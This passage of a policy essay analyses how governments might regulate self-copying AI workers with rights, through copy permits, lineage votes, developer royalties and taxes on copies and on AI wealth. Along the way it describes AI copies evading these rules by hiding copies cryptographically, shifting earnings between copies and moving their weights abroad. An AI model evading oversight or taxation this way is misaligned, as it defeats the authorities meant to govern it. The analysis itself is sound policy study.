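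The simplest way to evade a permit requirement for copies is to run one copy faster. An AI lawyer running at twice the speed does the work of two with only one permit. A quota on computing power would stop this, but it would also restrict weather forecasting, filmmaking and everything else that needs computers.

Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying uploads would make the change more sudden and more unequal, because cheaper computers would give the first uploads a bigger advantage. The same applies to a temporary ban on copying. If hardware prices halve every two years during a four-year ban, the wage floor drops from $20,000 to $8,750 before anyone can make a copy. When the ban ends, human lawyers face a fall in wages from $100,000 to $8,750, without the warning they would have had from a gradual decline.

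### Votes and benefits by lineage

Lawmakers could extend Shulman and Bostrom's vote-sharing rule to welfare payments, so that each lineage of copies received one vote and one basic income, however many members it had. This would disadvantage the members, because copies that had lived apart for 30 years and disagreed about everything would still share one vote, while human twins have one each.

The rule only works if officials can tell one lineage from another. A developer can make many different products from one trained model. If they all count as one lineage, AI systems with opposed goals have to share a vote. If each modified version starts a new lineage, an AI owner can create another voter just by giving a copy a little extra training.

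AI Frontiers suggests a narrower ban, on AI voting alone, which avoids the counting problem. It also mentions a ban on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, which would instead limit the returns on AI owners' savings. If AI owners could earn only 3% while humans earned 10%, even AI owners who consumed 1% of their wealth a year would fall behind humans who consumed 4%. AI owners might get around this by buying land or hardware, so the ban would have to cover those too, which would make it close to a ban on ownership.

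### A capped share for the developer

Developers have little reason to pay to train an AI system that will keep everything it earns. Filan and Salib discuss whether companies could profitably make AI systems with rights. Under one possible arrangement, each system would owe its developer a share of its earnings, up to a fixed total.

Suppose an AI lawyer and its copies owe the developer 20% of whatever they earn above their running and hardware costs, until they have paid $4 million. At a wage of $100,000 a year, each has $80,000 left after those costs and pays $16,000, so 100 of them would pay off the debt in two and a half years. But if copying pushes the wage down to $20,000 before then, the wage only covers their costs and the payments stop.

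The developer would do better with 20% of all wages, because a copy would need to earn $25,000 to keep $20,000. Clients would pay for the developer's share through higher fees. This version works like a patent royalty, and it ends when the lineage reaches the cap.

The effect of the cap depends on whether it applies to the whole lineage or to each copy. If the cap is $4 million for the whole lineage, later copies owe nothing once earlier ones have paid it. If it is $40,000 for each copy, 1,000 copies could owe $40 million, and the developer would profit from encouraging them to copy themselves. If copies didn't inherit the obligation, a lineage could escape it the same way it could escape a loan.

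Copies could also hide their earnings by selling to each other. For example, one copy could draft a contract and sell it for $1 to another copy in a country where that copy owes no share of its earnings. The second copy could then sell the contract to the client for $1,000. Tax authorities already have this problem with multinational companies.

### Taxing copies

Hanson thought voters might demand that politicians do something about competition from uploads. In that case, he wrote, politicians would do better to tax uploads and copies than to forbid them, and should give the money to the people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads.

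To see why, suppose in the contract lawyer example that 1,000 human lawyers keep working and clients always spend $100 million a year. The clients' gain is the most they would have paid to get the lower price.

| Rule | Wage | AI lawyers | Human lawyers' loss | Tax revenue | Clients' gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on copying | $100,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Tax of $20,000 per copy | $40,000 | 1,500 | $60 million | $30 million | $92 million | $62 million |
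| No tax | $20,000 | 4,000 | $80 million | $0 | $161 million | $81 million |

The tax preserves about three-quarters of the gain from copying, but it raises only half of what human lawyers lose. A higher tax would leave the lawyers better off, though in this example only a tax high enough to stop copying altogether would restore their full income. Most of the gain goes to clients, so clients would have to fund part of any full compensation. Hanson also warned that governments would struggle to identify the losers, and that political systems have often failed to find deals that benefit everyone.

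With the tax revenue, each human lawyer has $70,000 a year, while each AI lawyer has just enough to keep running. This is the transfer from poor to rich that Hanson noticed, but once wages have adjusted, the AI lawyer charges $40,000 instead of $20,000, so its clients pay the tax. Copies bear the cost themselves if the tax arrives unexpectedly, after they have borrowed money for hardware and before enough of them have shut down to raise the wage.

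### A tax that keeps wealth shares steady

A tax on copies would not stop AIs that make few copies of themselves from building up wealth through patient saving. Taxing AIs' wealth and giving the revenue to humans could keep each group's share of total wealth constant.

Let *h* be humans' share of all wealth, and let *g* be the gap between the growth rates of AI and human wealth before the tax. A tax at rate *t* lowers the growth rate of AI wealth by *t*. For every dollar humans own, AI owners have (1 − *h*)/*h* dollars, so the payments raise the growth rate of human wealth by *t*(1 − *h*)/*h*. Together, the two effects close the gap by

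*t* + *t*(1 − *h*)/*h* = *t*/*h*.

To close it completely, *t*/*h* must equal *g*, so the tax rate has to be

*t* = *gh*.

In the earlier example, the gap is three percentage points, so the tax is 1.5% a year if humans own half of everything.

| Human share to be held steady | Tax on AI wealth | Payment as a share of human wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
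| 1% | 0.03% | 2.97% |

The tax rate is highest when AI owners have the least wealth, because the revenue from taxing a small fortune adds almost nothing to a large one. At that stage, the tax has to work by slowing the growth of AI wealth.

The formula assumes that humans add the payments to their wealth. If they spend all of the payments immediately, the tax has to be the full 3%.

The tax rate must also change if returns diverge, because the gap depends on what each group earns as well as on what it spends. If AI owners earn 20% while humans still earn 10%, the gap is 13 points, and keeping the human share at half takes a 6.5% tax. If the government kept the rate at 1.5%, the human share would fall to *t*/*g*, or about 11.5%, and then stop falling, because the same rate would bring in more for every dollar humans owned as AI owners became richer. If the gap later shrank back to three points,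 the same tax would slowly bring the share back to half.

A government that adjusted the tax rate every year to protect the human share would give humans less reason to save. If they began to consume 6% of their wealth instead of 4%, the gap would grow to five points and the tax on AI owners would rise to 2.5%. AI owners would be paying for the extra spending and could reasonably object.

Hanson's warning against especially heavy taxes on uploads is relevant here, since he thought a similar argument applied to AI systems capable of wanting to revolt. A 1.5% tax takes 15% of the income of an owner who earns a 10% return. A 6.5% tax takes about a third of the income of an owner who earns 20%, and humans with the same income would not owe it.

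An AI owner can't reduce a flat wealth tax by copying itself. But if the tax exempted small fortunes, each copy could claim its own exemption, as it could with the estate tax exclusion. Lawmakers who want to spare poor AI owners would have to give a single exemption to the whole lineage, meaning an AI and all its copies, which again raises the problem of deciding who belongs to it.

### Hidden copies and other countries

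Hanson expected that even a world government might fail to stop covert copying, since uploads could use cryptography to hide. The tax of $20,000 per copy gives an AI lawyer a strong reason to hide its copies. If inspectors find 1% of hidden copies each year, the fine must exceed $2 million to make hiding unprofitable, and a copy on a subsistence wage could never pay that. A government would probably have to fine the owners of data centers instead, because they have buildings and bank accounts it can seize.

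Copies are difficult to count even when none of them hides. Ten copies could share one registered identity and take turns signing contracts. Billing 60 hours of work in a single day would expose a human lawyer's fraud, but it wouldn't show that an AI lawyer was more than one copy, because one fast copy could have done all the work. Hoel and Aguirre want AI systems to be registered, with decisions that humans can read in court. A register would make it easier to find whoever is responsible for a known copy, but it could not reveal an unregistered one.

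A tax on the amount of computing used avoids the need to count copies. But it would have to cover ordinary software too, or owners would disguise AI workers as something else.

Copies can also leave the country. An AI lawyer can send its weights and memory abroad in the time it takes to transfer a large file. If copies abroad pay no tax and can work for domestic clients online, they will offer to work for $20,000, and the government will collect almost nothing from the copies at home. A tax on clients for the AI work they buy, wherever the AI runs, would be harder to avoid. A tax on land, power plants and data centers would be even harder to avoid, because they don't move.

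For a wealth tax, owners moving their wealth is a bigger problem than counting the owners. If AI owners hide half their wealth, a 3% tax on the rest initially raises as much as a 1.5% tax on everything. But the hidden half is untaxed and grows faster, so the rate on the visible half has to keep rising, which gives owners more reason to hide that too. Hanson thought bans on uploads would face a similar problem, because some country would develop uploads anyway unless there were a world government or strong agreements between countries. A country that acts alone can protect its welfare budget and elections from copies much more easily than it can protect its wages.

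### Is copying a kind of reproduction?

If AI systems are beings whose interests matter, a quota on copying resembles a limit on having children. Governments have committed grave abuses to enforce such limits on humans, as China did with forced abortions and sterilizations under its one-child policy. A defender of AI rights could fairly ask why a copy that would support itself and be glad to exist should need a permit.

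A limit on copying can be unjust even if a government can enforce it painlessly, by restricting hardware rather than violating anyone's body. A developer may also have trained an AI system to want to copy itself, or could have trained that wish out, but this doesn't settle whether the limit is just, because human wishes have causes too.

The usual reply is that copying harms others, as it clearly does when an AI that owns property makes thousands of copies of itself to collect a basic income or win an election.

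The reply is weaker when the only harm is competition for work. Human children also grow up to compete for jobs, and few people think that justifies limiting births. In the lawyer example, untaxed copying costs human lawyers $80 million a year, while their clients gain $161 million. The lawyers may deserve compensation, but it is hard to see why they should be able to veto the copying.

Speed complicates this comparison. A child takes two decades to enter the labor market, which gives other workers time to retrain or retire, but an AI lawyer can make a thousand copies of itself in a week. This speed is a reason to limit how many copies a lineage makes each year, but not how many it makes in total.

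A rule aimed at a particular harm is also easier to defend than a limit on the number of copies. An endowment requirement stops parents from leaving others to support their copies, and a single vote for each lineage stops them from winning elections by making more copies. Under both rules, an AI system that can pay for another copy can still make one, whereas a quota would stop it even if the copy harmed nobody.
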